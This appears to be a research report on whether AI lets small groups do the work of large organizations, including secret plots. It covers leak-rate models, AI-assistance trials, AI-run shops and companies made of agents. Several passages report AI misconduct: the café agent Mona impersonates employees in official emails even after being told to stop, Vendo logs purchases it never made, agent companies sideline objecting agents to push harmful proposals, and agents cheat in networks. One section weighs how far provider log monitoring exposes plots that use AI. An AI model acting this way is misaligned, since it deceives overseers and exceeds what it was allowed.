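The correction didn't change the results for groups of constant size, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected formula.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) lasted 6 years with up to 30,000 people involved, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same figure. Faulty forensic work at the FBI, with up to 500 people over 6 years, gives about 245 in a million. With these rates, the chance of exposure within ten years is:

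| People who know | At the lowest leak rate | At the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08% | 4.8% |
| 2,000 | 7.8% | 98% |

Reducing the group from 2,000 to 20 therefore makes a very large difference at the highest rate and a modest one at the lowest. The reduction also matters much less for short plots. Over one month, even at the highest rate, a group of 2,000 has only a 3.2 percent chance of exposure, compared with 0.04 percent for a group of 20.

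The leak rates are the weakest part of the model. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that didn't. This would make p, the estimated leak rate, too high. Grimes also counted whole workforces as if everyone knew, which makes p too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees had known about the surveillance, the estimate would be 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledges both problems and chose large headcounts to be generous to the conspirators. But nobody knows which error is larger, so p could be too high or too low overall.

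Hagen also argues that the three cases are too few and too different to support a general rate. For instance, researchers published the Tuskegee results in medical journals. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed the scandals were colleagues who found out, not conspirators. Exposure also isn't always failure, because a coup needs to stay secret only until it has succeeded, and a government already in power may survive being found out.

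The formula has a flaw when groups are very large. The rate can't exceed one exposure per time unit, however many people know, so the answer depends on the unit. For the 411,000 people Grimes assigns to a faked moon landing, the chance of exposure reaches 95 percent after 3.7 years if the calculation uses yearly rates, but after 1.8 years if it uses weekly ones. For 20 or 2,000 people, the choice of unit hardly matters.

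AI may shrink the staff more than it shrinks N, the number of people who know the secret. If an organization of 2,000 tells only 20 people what the work is for, replacing the other 1,980 with AI leaves N at 20. But the replacement also removes people who might work out the secret, as the NSA and FBI whistleblowers did.

The provider's logs could cancel out this benefit. Suppose the provider's monitoring adds a constant exposure rate of 1 percent a year. The 20 people then have a 9.6 percent chance of exposure within ten years at the lowest leak rate, which is higher than the 7.8 percent for 2,000 people without AI. At the highest leak rate, their chance is 14 percent, still far below the 98 percent for the larger group. Whether AI makes a plot less likely to be exposed therefore depends on how likely the provider is to detect it compared with how likely people are to leak it.

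### What concealment costs

Secrecy makes work harder because people can't use information they aren't given. A planner who doesn't know that a shipment contains insulin may choose a truck without refrigeration. An AI system makes the same mistake if its operators hide the contents from it, and the operators also can't ask an outside specialist to check the plan. AI would then help less than in an open trial, but it could still help more than people do, because a team afraid to consult a customs lawyer can ask a model a general question about customs law.

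Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) studied how secrecy affects organization, using three illegal price-fixing conspiracies among American makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s. According to Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, legal businesses work best when they decentralize complex work and centralize simple work. The conspirators did the opposite. Fixing turbine prices required the most information, yet the turbine conspiracy was the most centralized. The switchgear and transformer conspiracies were simpler and more decentralized, and their participants were more likely to be convicted.

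This suggests that the turbine conspirators gave up some efficiency for safety, but a comparison of who talked to whom doesn't show how much. If secrecy forces complex information through a few people, those people become a bottleneck. AI that sorts and summarizes the information might then help a secret organization more than an open one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Later research doesn't give much firmer guidance. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014) reviews studies of criminals, terrorists and secret political movements. Many of these studies describe a trade-off between secrecy and easy communication, but some find that greater risk makes networks more centralized, while others find that it makes them less so. Many researchers expect secret groups to keep contacts to a minimum, and one study found only 9 percent of the possible links in use. In the three conspiracies Baker and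 Faulkner studied, the figure was between 23 and 36 percent. Researchers also often assume that leaders design these networks, although there is little evidence that members can see the whole structure.

### Adding the conditions to a trial

Researchers could have every group do two similar relief jobs in random order, one under easy conditions and one under a single difficult condition, and measure how far each group's score falls under the difficult condition. If scores on the two jobs correlate at 0.5, the falls vary about as much as single scores do, so detecting a difference of one standard deviation again takes about 16 groups per arm. If the scores are unrelated, it takes about 32.

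To test opposition, researchers could hire a team of five and pay it more the further a group's score drops. These opponents could send false stock reports or rent trucks before the planners do, within a fixed budget and only inside the simulated world. They will improve with practice, so they should face the study arms in random order. Some opponents should have AI and others should not. One average per group isn't enough, because a group that starts at 80 and ends at 40 has a different problem from one that scores 60 throughout. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), which had people and automated defenders play 40 rounds of a cyber-defense game, also looks at response times and at what defenders do after a success or a failure.

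To test the effect of friction, the researchers should give every group the same schedule of disruptions, including ones that trigger no warning, such as a stock table missing its last rows. Problems that affect only software would be unfair to the teams with AI, so some should affect people, such as a supervisor being away for two days. The researchers could also schedule the mid-study model updates that Paskov and colleagues warn against. Some teams with AI would lose it completely for two days, and others would have to switch to an older open-weight model.

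To test secrecy, researchers could give each group a harmless secret, such as the convoy's starting point, and a rule that only people who need it may know it. An observer would read a random sample of outside messages and, in some groups, the AI logs, and the group would lose points if the observer guessed the secret. This would measure how much work the precautions add, but not how often real plotters reveal secrets, because volunteers who leak the location of an imaginary depot risk nothing and have no guilt that might lead them to confess.

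### What a wargame can establish

A trial with a live opponent is a kind of wargame, an exercise in which people make decisions against each other and umpires or a computer work out the consequences. Wargames are good at revealing problems that planners hadn't thought of, but much worse at showing how often those problems would occur, since each game is only one observation. If a small team beats its opponents in all ten independent games, its true chance of losing could still be as high as 26 percent. Replaying the game with the same umpires also repeats their assumptions. For example, whether they rule that a false stock report delays a convoy by an hour or a day largely determines how much opposition matters in the result.

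Organizers may also restrict the opponent until the plan works. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet early on. The organizers refloated the ships and limited what he could do afterwards. They continued because thousands of people were there to train, but the later results no longer showed how the fleet would fare against an unrestricted opponent. In a headcount trial, researchers should fix the permitted moves before the first game and publish every move the umpires disallow. If the opponents cripple the small teams on the first day, the researchers should record that score before restarting.

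## What have controlled trials of AI assistance found so far?

One person with AI can sometimes match two people without it, but the trials closest to the proposed experiment tested no more than a few people working together. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. AI made novices four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks but barely helped novices working in a laboratory. Programmers who adopted it saved nearly three times as many changes to their code but released only 30 percent more software.

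### One person with AI against a pair

The Procter & Gamble trial in *The Cybernetic Teammate* comes closest to measuring how far AI lets fewer people do the same work, because participants worked either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. It ran from May to July 2024 with GPT-4 and, in July, GPT-4o. The published version analyzes 791 people, 15 more than the 2025 working paper. Each pair consisted of a researcher or engineer and someone from the commercial side, who worked together by video for a day. Both pairs and individuals wrote down five ideas for a real business problem, chose one and developed it into a proposal.

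The gains described earlier, compared with one person working without AI, were 0.37 standard deviations (about 9.6 percent) for one person with AI and 0.24 (about 6.3 percent) for a pair without it. AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge a partner would have brought. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference disappeared.

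The paper estimates that about 60 percent of the gain for people working alone came from AI replacing a partner. The other 40 percent would be help that pairs also got, since AI raised pairs' scores by 0.15 standard deviations, about 40 percent of the 0.37 gain for people working alone. But, as noted earlier, the trial doesn't establish whether AI helped pairs at all, so the split is highly uncertain.

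A human partner may still have helped with judgment. Unaided pairs chose the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with 37 percent for individuals and pairs who used AI. Pairs with AI also produced top proposals most often. About 15 percent of their proposals ranked in the top tenth, compared with 8 percent for individuals with AI and 6 percent for individuals without it. The gap between pairs with AI and individuals with AI could be due to chance. If it is real, replacing the human partner with AI would lower average quality only slightly, but the loss would matter more when a group needs one excellent plan.

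The trial gives very little evidence about replacing hundreds of people, because it doesn't show how quality grows in teams larger than two. If every doubling of the team adds 0.24 standard deviations, a hundred people would score about 1.6 above one person, and AI would have to help four times as much as it did in the trial for one person to match them. If instead the second person adds 0.24 and each further person adds half as much as the one before, no team would score more than 0.48 above one person, and one person with AI would already come close to matching a team of any size. The trial's results are equally consistent with both assumptions.

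Developing a product idea also takes very few people. Procter & Gamble already uses very small teams at this stage, and a pair has only one link to maintain, compared with 495 for the hundred people in ten teams described earlier.

### Advertisements made with an AI agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) tested AI that could act on its own. In October 2024, they gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with either another person or an agent that used GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit text and choose or generate images, but only people could submit the finished ads.

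People working with the agent submitted 50 percent more ads per person than people working in human pairs. The published estimates imply that each member of a human pair submitted about four ads, so a person with the agent submitted about six, fewer than the roughly eight a pair submitted together. If output grows in proportion to the number of people, one person with AI did the work of about 1.5 people.

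However, nobody in the trial worked alone without AI. Someone with neither an agent nor a partner to consult might also have made six ads, in which case the agent added nothing to the total. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap but think the agent did help, because earlier studies found that AI makes people working alone more productive.

On a seven-point scale, raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.33 points higher and the images 0.13 points lower, and they said they were equally likely to click on either kind of ad. The human-AI ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where users saw them nearly five million times in early 2025. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. Based on the published standard error, their click rates probably didn't differ by much more than 5 percent. That estimate adjusts for the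 ads' quality ratings, but the ratings differed too little between the groups for the adjustment to change it much.

People working with the agent made 62 percent fewer edits to the text themselves but sent 62 percent more messages, about 33 in 40 minutes instead of 20. Directing one agent therefore took work, and the trial doesn't show how many a person could direct at once.

### From written answers to laboratory work

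Two studies published in 2026 gave biology novices similar AI models from mid-2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 participants on computer-based tasks, such as answering difficult questions and writing code. They randomly assigned some participants to work with or without AI and had others alternate between the two. All participants could search the internet, and they were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

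Experts did four of the eight sets of tasks without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those four. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI alone often did better than the novices using it, so the people directing a system can also make it perform worse.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a sequence of tasks with no human guidance. A randomly chosen half could use AI models, with some safeguards switched off, as well as the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

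Too few people finished to show whether AI helped. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the success rate to about 20 percent. People with AI got further on average, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it may have had no effect.

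Both studies used the same generation of models, so the models' age can't explain the gap between the results. Part of the explanation is that a practical job has many steps, and a novice must succeed at all of them to finish. Suppose a job has ten steps and a novice succeeds at each one 76 percent of the time. About 6 percent of novices then finish. If AI raises the success rate at every step to 80 percent, about 11 percent finish, but a trial of 153 people would probably be too small to detect that improvement.

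AI may also have helped most with things that weren't stopping participants. Those without AI could look up instructions online, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but it often recommended the wrong materials for one of them.

In the relief job, there could be a similar gap between writing a delivery plan and getting the deliveries made. If five operators write plans as good as a hundred planners do, that shows how many planners they can replace, but not whether they can find another driver when one doesn't turn up or get a depot to open early. The laboratory trial is only a loose guide to that gap because its participants were beginners. A relief agency employs people who already know the practical work, and may need AI only for the planning.

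### How much faster do programmers work?

Software development has the most evidence from experienced workers. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which developers worked on their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the earlier trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speedup of 6 percent overall, and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

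METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer had ten two-hour tasks that AI didn't speed up and one 20-hour task that it cut to 2 hours, AI would reduce the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45 percent. If the developer withheld the 20-hour task, the measured saving would be zero.

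Developers also had trouble reporting their hours when they worked on something else while an agent was busy. If someone runs three agents on three tasks for two hours, a log that counts two hours for each task shows six hours of work instead of two. This error matters especially for measuring headcount, because a small team would get much of its advantage from running many agents at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw data suggest.

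In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on a different task. They had people reproduce the results of 20 research papers from the papers' code and data, and working with an AI agent cut the time by more than half. The true saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit before the work was done. However, the study was small, and the improvement since METR's trials may not all come from better models, because AI may help more with a stranger's code than with a project that a developer has maintained for years.

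### From code to finished software

For an organization, the amount of finished work matters more than individual speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

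The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, but the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Most firms would probably gain less, because this company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many recent projects, where the gains were larger.

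Much of the burden fell on code reviewers. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that the software did not get noticeably worse, although some problems take longer than a few months to appear.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, from writing code to shipping it, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. Between 2022 and 2026, AI tools progressed from completing lines of code to working on whole tasks unsupervised. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of these tools. The last column is a rough conversion that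 assumes output is proportional to the number of developers.

| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it | Developers with AI needed to match 100 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 6 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 26 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 | 36 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 40 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 67 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 77 |

Counting lines of code suggests that six developers could replace a hundred, but counting releases suggests it would take 77. Even releases may overstate the gain, because the number of new apps in four large app stores grew moderately but total use of new apps didn't increase. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users hadn't found them yet.

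Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how badly AI's output substitutes for the human work that follows it, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code can't make up for missing human work at all. For a single stage that depends equally on code x and human effort h, this gives an output of

y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

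If the amount of code, x, rises from 1 to 2.8 while human effort, h, stays at 1, output rises by 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. If human effort also doubled, output would rise by 127 percent. The example shows why producing more code soon adds little when human effort stays the same, although the equal weights are invented and Demirer and colleagues' own model chains several stages together.

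These data are observational, so other changes in the year separating the two groups may have affected the results. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI. The figures also come mostly from public projects, and a company that sells software may have stronger reasons to finish its projects.

### What this means for the size of an organization

Reviewing limits how far a software company can shrink, as field inspections did for the inspection agency. Suppose a company has 80 people who write code and 20 who review it. If AI doubles what each writer produces, 40 writers can do the work of 80. There is just as much code to review, so the company still needs 20 reviewers. It can shrink from 100 people to 60, but it can't halve its staff unless it also automates the reviewing or does less of it.

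Some developers already seem to be checking less code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, who appear to run many agents, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. If a small team matches a large one partly by checking less, a headcount study should report the reduced checking separately, as it should for Maven's strikes.

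Companies that build AI may be getting more out of it than these studies suggest. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that AI coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher at Anthropic achieves, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That may be wrong, because Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code grew far more than any measure of finished work.

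All of this evidence is old for a technology that changes so quickly. The Procter & Gamble and advertising trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, both biology studies used models from mid-2025, and the company's data end in April 2026. None covers models released since the summer of 2026. The newer results suggest larger savings on individual tasks than the 2025 trials showed, and better models could also do more of the reviewing that now limits finished output.

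People also need time to learn how to use AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, the initial 12 percent rise would let 89 developers with AI do the work of 100. After about nine months of use, the figure was between 50 and 67, depending on how strictly the analysis controls for other changes over time. Some of that improvement may have come from better models released in the meantime, and the data can't separate their effect from that of practice. Either way, a one-day trial with beginners would have missed most of the improvement.

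## What happens when AI agents run businesses and simulated companies?

AI agents have run a vending business, a shop and a café, and so far only the vending business seems to have made money. Unlike the trials described above, where people did the work with AI's help, these projects put AI in charge and use people mainly for what it can't do. They therefore show more directly which jobs still need a person. But few of them include a human-run business for comparison, so they give almost no headcount equivalents.

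### A vending business with three agents

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

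The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers qualified for its 25 percent employee discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

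In the second phase, described in Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent now had software for tracking customers, a web browser and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic found that making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped a great deal. But the models and tools changed during the same months, and customers were getting tired of asking for discounts, so nobody knows how much each change contributed.

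Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused only about one in nine of the first agent's requests to treat customers leniently. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. For example, neither objected when an employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. In Garicano's theory of hierarchies, a boss is useful because the boss knows things the workers don't, but a copy of the same model seldom does. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other custom goods, was more useful, probably because it had a clearly separate job.

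The agents still needed a lot of human help with deliveries, shelves and customer disputes, and their customers were mostly friendly. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked it into giving away its entire stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

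By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more positive, saying he doubted that people could do much better than the vending agent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The article gives no profit figures to support this, and Petersson's company builds the system.

### A shop and a café

Andon Labs then tried bigger businesses. It signed a three-year lease for Andon Market in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). The shop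 was ready for opening day in April 2026, but Luna had not scheduled any staff (SFist, *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI*, 2026).

*When an AI agent opens a new store* gave an early revenue figure of only $2,000 for the shop. In it, Andon Labs' other co-founder, Axel Backlund, said Luna could do each of the tasks involved in running a store, but that "a strategic element" might be missing. The shop had still not made a profit by August. In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was losing money but its staff were content.

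Luna's best-known decision, to dismiss an employee, needed a lot of human help. The agent had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had no legal power to dismiss anyone, because Andon Labs is the employer.

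An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages the Stockholm café that opened in mid-April 2026. Mona was good at setting the business up. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at daily operations, ordering too much bread on some days and ordering too late for the baristas to make sandwiches on others. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, since Mona lost track of orders once they dropped out of that text.

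PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes more failures by Mona, the AI running the café. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also used an employee's name to sign emails to the alcohol licensing department, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same with another employee's name.

About a month after opening, the café had taken in a little over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of more than $21,000, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish*, 2026). Business was no better in November, when most days brought fewer than 10 purchases and, on many of those days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded revenue (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a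 Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026). A human manager might also have lost money with so few customers, so this one café can't show whether the manager or the location was the problem.

Running an organization also means handling many things at once, which another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, struggled to do. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked it to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. It rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived together. It also recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The false records may be the most serious of these failures, because an operator reading them would have concluded that all was well.

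### How many people did the agents replace?

The AI agent that runs Andon Market has replaced at most one manager. The shop has two full-time employees, and it would probably have needed a third if a person had done the buying, pricing and hiring. If Andon Labs' staff spend 10 hours a week reviewing the agent's decisions and dealing with problems (an invented figure), the shop needs 2.25 full-time people instead of three, a ratio of about 1.3. This ratio assumes a human manager would have done no better than the agent, which may be wrong, since the shop is losing money.

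Leaving some workers out of the count makes revenue per person look much higher. Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, and expects companies with "basically" no people in them to undercut existing ones. As with Maven, the count should include outside labor. Suppose a company has 3 employees, earns $30 million a year and spends $12 million of that on contractors who cost $100,000 each. It uses the work of 123 people, not 3, so its revenue per person is about $244,000 instead of $10 million. AI can account only for the difference between those 123 people and the number a similar company would need without it.

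A proper comparison would need many shops, some managed by humans and others by AI. By the earlier formula, detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 16 shops of each kind. If each shop started with $100,000, as Andon Market did, the starting budgets alone would total $3.2 million.

Petersson suggests a cheaper approach, in which a company lets AI run a "shadow copy" of the business and sees where the copy fails. Both versions would receive the same orders and complaints, so the company could compare the AI with a human organization. But customers would never see the copy's prices, and employees would never have to follow its schedules, so the company would learn where the AI's decisions differ from its own, but often not which would have worked better.

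### A simulated year of trading

A simulation can repeat the same business many times. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. It must pay a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt after missing ten days (*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*). Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

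The test is unusually long. An Andon Labs slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2026) gives about 2,000 turns for one run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests it lists. Length matters because a rare mistake becomes likely over enough turns. An agent with a 0.1 percent chance of a ruinous mistake on each turn would get through 175 turns safely 84 percent of the time, but 2,000 turns only 14 percent of the time.

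The first version of Vending-Bench had a human baseline of $844, and the best models of 2025 made thousands of dollars on average, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs Project Vend testing autonomous AI agents*. For the second version, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. The two versions differ, so the amounts aren't strictly comparable, but they show that how well a model appears to do depends heavily on the baseline. A model that earned $6,300 would make more than seven times the human baseline but only a tenth of what Andon Labs estimated for a good strategy.

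*Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026) judged that the leading models were still far below $63,000. GPT-5.1, for example, trusted dishonest suppliers, paid them before delivery and overpaid for soda. Newer models may be much closer.

Even a perfect score would provide little evidence about organizations, because one person can run a vending machine. An operator could start a thousand copies of the agent and manage a thousand machines, but people would still have to fill them. Simulated customers also respond to price, season and weather as programmers have specified. The café's biggest problem is that hardly anyone comes in, and a simulation can reproduce this shortage of customers only if its programmers already know what makes people choose one café over another.

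### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with individual freelancers, not with an organization. It contains 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work (Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*). An agent has to complete a whole project, and human judges then compare its work with a paid professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

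Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best system's automation rate rose from 2.5 percent when the test came out in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. That is an increase from about 6 projects to about 39. The share of hours that AI could do may be lower than 16 percent. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours (Scale AI), but the average was at least 25, because some projects were very long. If all 39 projects were in the shorter half, they would account for at most about 450 hours, or 7.5 percent of the total.

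GDPval's method for estimating hours saved, described earlier, also works here. Suppose a freelancer spends an hour reviewing AI's attempt at an 11.5-hour project and does the whole project themselves if the attempt fails. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the average project takes 12.2 hours, longer than without AI. At 16.1 percent, it takes 10.6 hours, so about 93 freelancers could do the work of 100. AI starts to save time above a success rate of 8.7 percent, which the best systems passed within the test's first nine months. The calculation may underestimate the savings, since a freelancer can often fix a flawed result instead of discarding it.

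Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this kind of test are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply full automation of a profession. A client has already decided what the project should achieve and written the instructions. In a large organization, many people work on making those decisions and fitting the finished pieces together. A score of 100 percent would therefore show that an operator could do without freelancers, but not how many managers they would still need.

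### Companies made of agents

Researchers have also built small companies in which every employee is an AI agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such companies with a single agent running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution was harmful.

Ten of the tasks were for a consulting firm, which had to write a proposal for a client. The firm had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other. Each task was based on a real case in which a US regulator had accused a company of breaking the law. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted to grow. In the real case, a lender had pursued that goal by discriminating against borrowers. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents, who had to approve each other's work.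 One team built a system to recommend news articles, some of them false but popular. The other built a system to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

AI graders scored the consulting proposals for business value and for how well they respected principles from Claude's constitution. The software had measurable results, such as the share of false articles it recommended or sepsis cases it missed. The table shows how much higher or lower the companies scored than a single agent, on scales from 0 to 1.

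| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

On all three kinds of task, the companies using Claude Opus 4.1 got better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically. People who rated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing which came from a company also found the companies' proposals less ethical, so the graders weren't simply rewarding cautious wording. Single agents refused more often, but that explains only about 22 percent of the ethics gap in consulting.

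With Opus 4.5, the gaps nearly disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment. In consulting, the gap shrank mainly because the companies lost their business advantage, while single agents' scores barely changed. Much of that advantage may therefore have come from a willingness to propose harmful things rather than from better teamwork. The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap. Companies of GPT-5-mini agents had worse business results than a single agent, partly because they couldn't send emails in the right format.

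These results don't show how many people the agents could match, because the study compares agents only with other agents. A company of 16 agents that beats a single agent might match two human consultants or twenty.

How the companies went wrong matters more for power grabs. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The work continued without the objectors, and the final proposal seldom contained a refusal.

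An earlier section described the hope that AI models trained to refuse could preserve the check that human staff provide. These results suggest that one or two refusing agents may not be enough, since the other agents can work around them. Plotters can work around reluctant people too, but a person cut out of the emails can still call a journalist, whereas the consulting agents could write only to the contacts on their list.

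### Checking the work of hundreds of agents

An operator with hundreds of agents can read only a small part of what they produce. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, described earlier, up to 30 percent of agents cheated in networks of 256, or about 77 agents. An operator who checked the work of ten agents at random would have had about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that cheated. But the operator would have caught only about three of them, and the work of the other 74 would have stayed in the finished product.

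The operators would have to check everything to find all the errors. At ten minutes each, 256 pieces of work take about 43 hours to check, which three operators could manage in two days. If each of the 256 agents finished one piece an hour for a 40-hour week, there would be 10,240 pieces, and checking them would take about 43 full-time people. The operators would need a department to do this, unless they accepted the errors or automated the checking.

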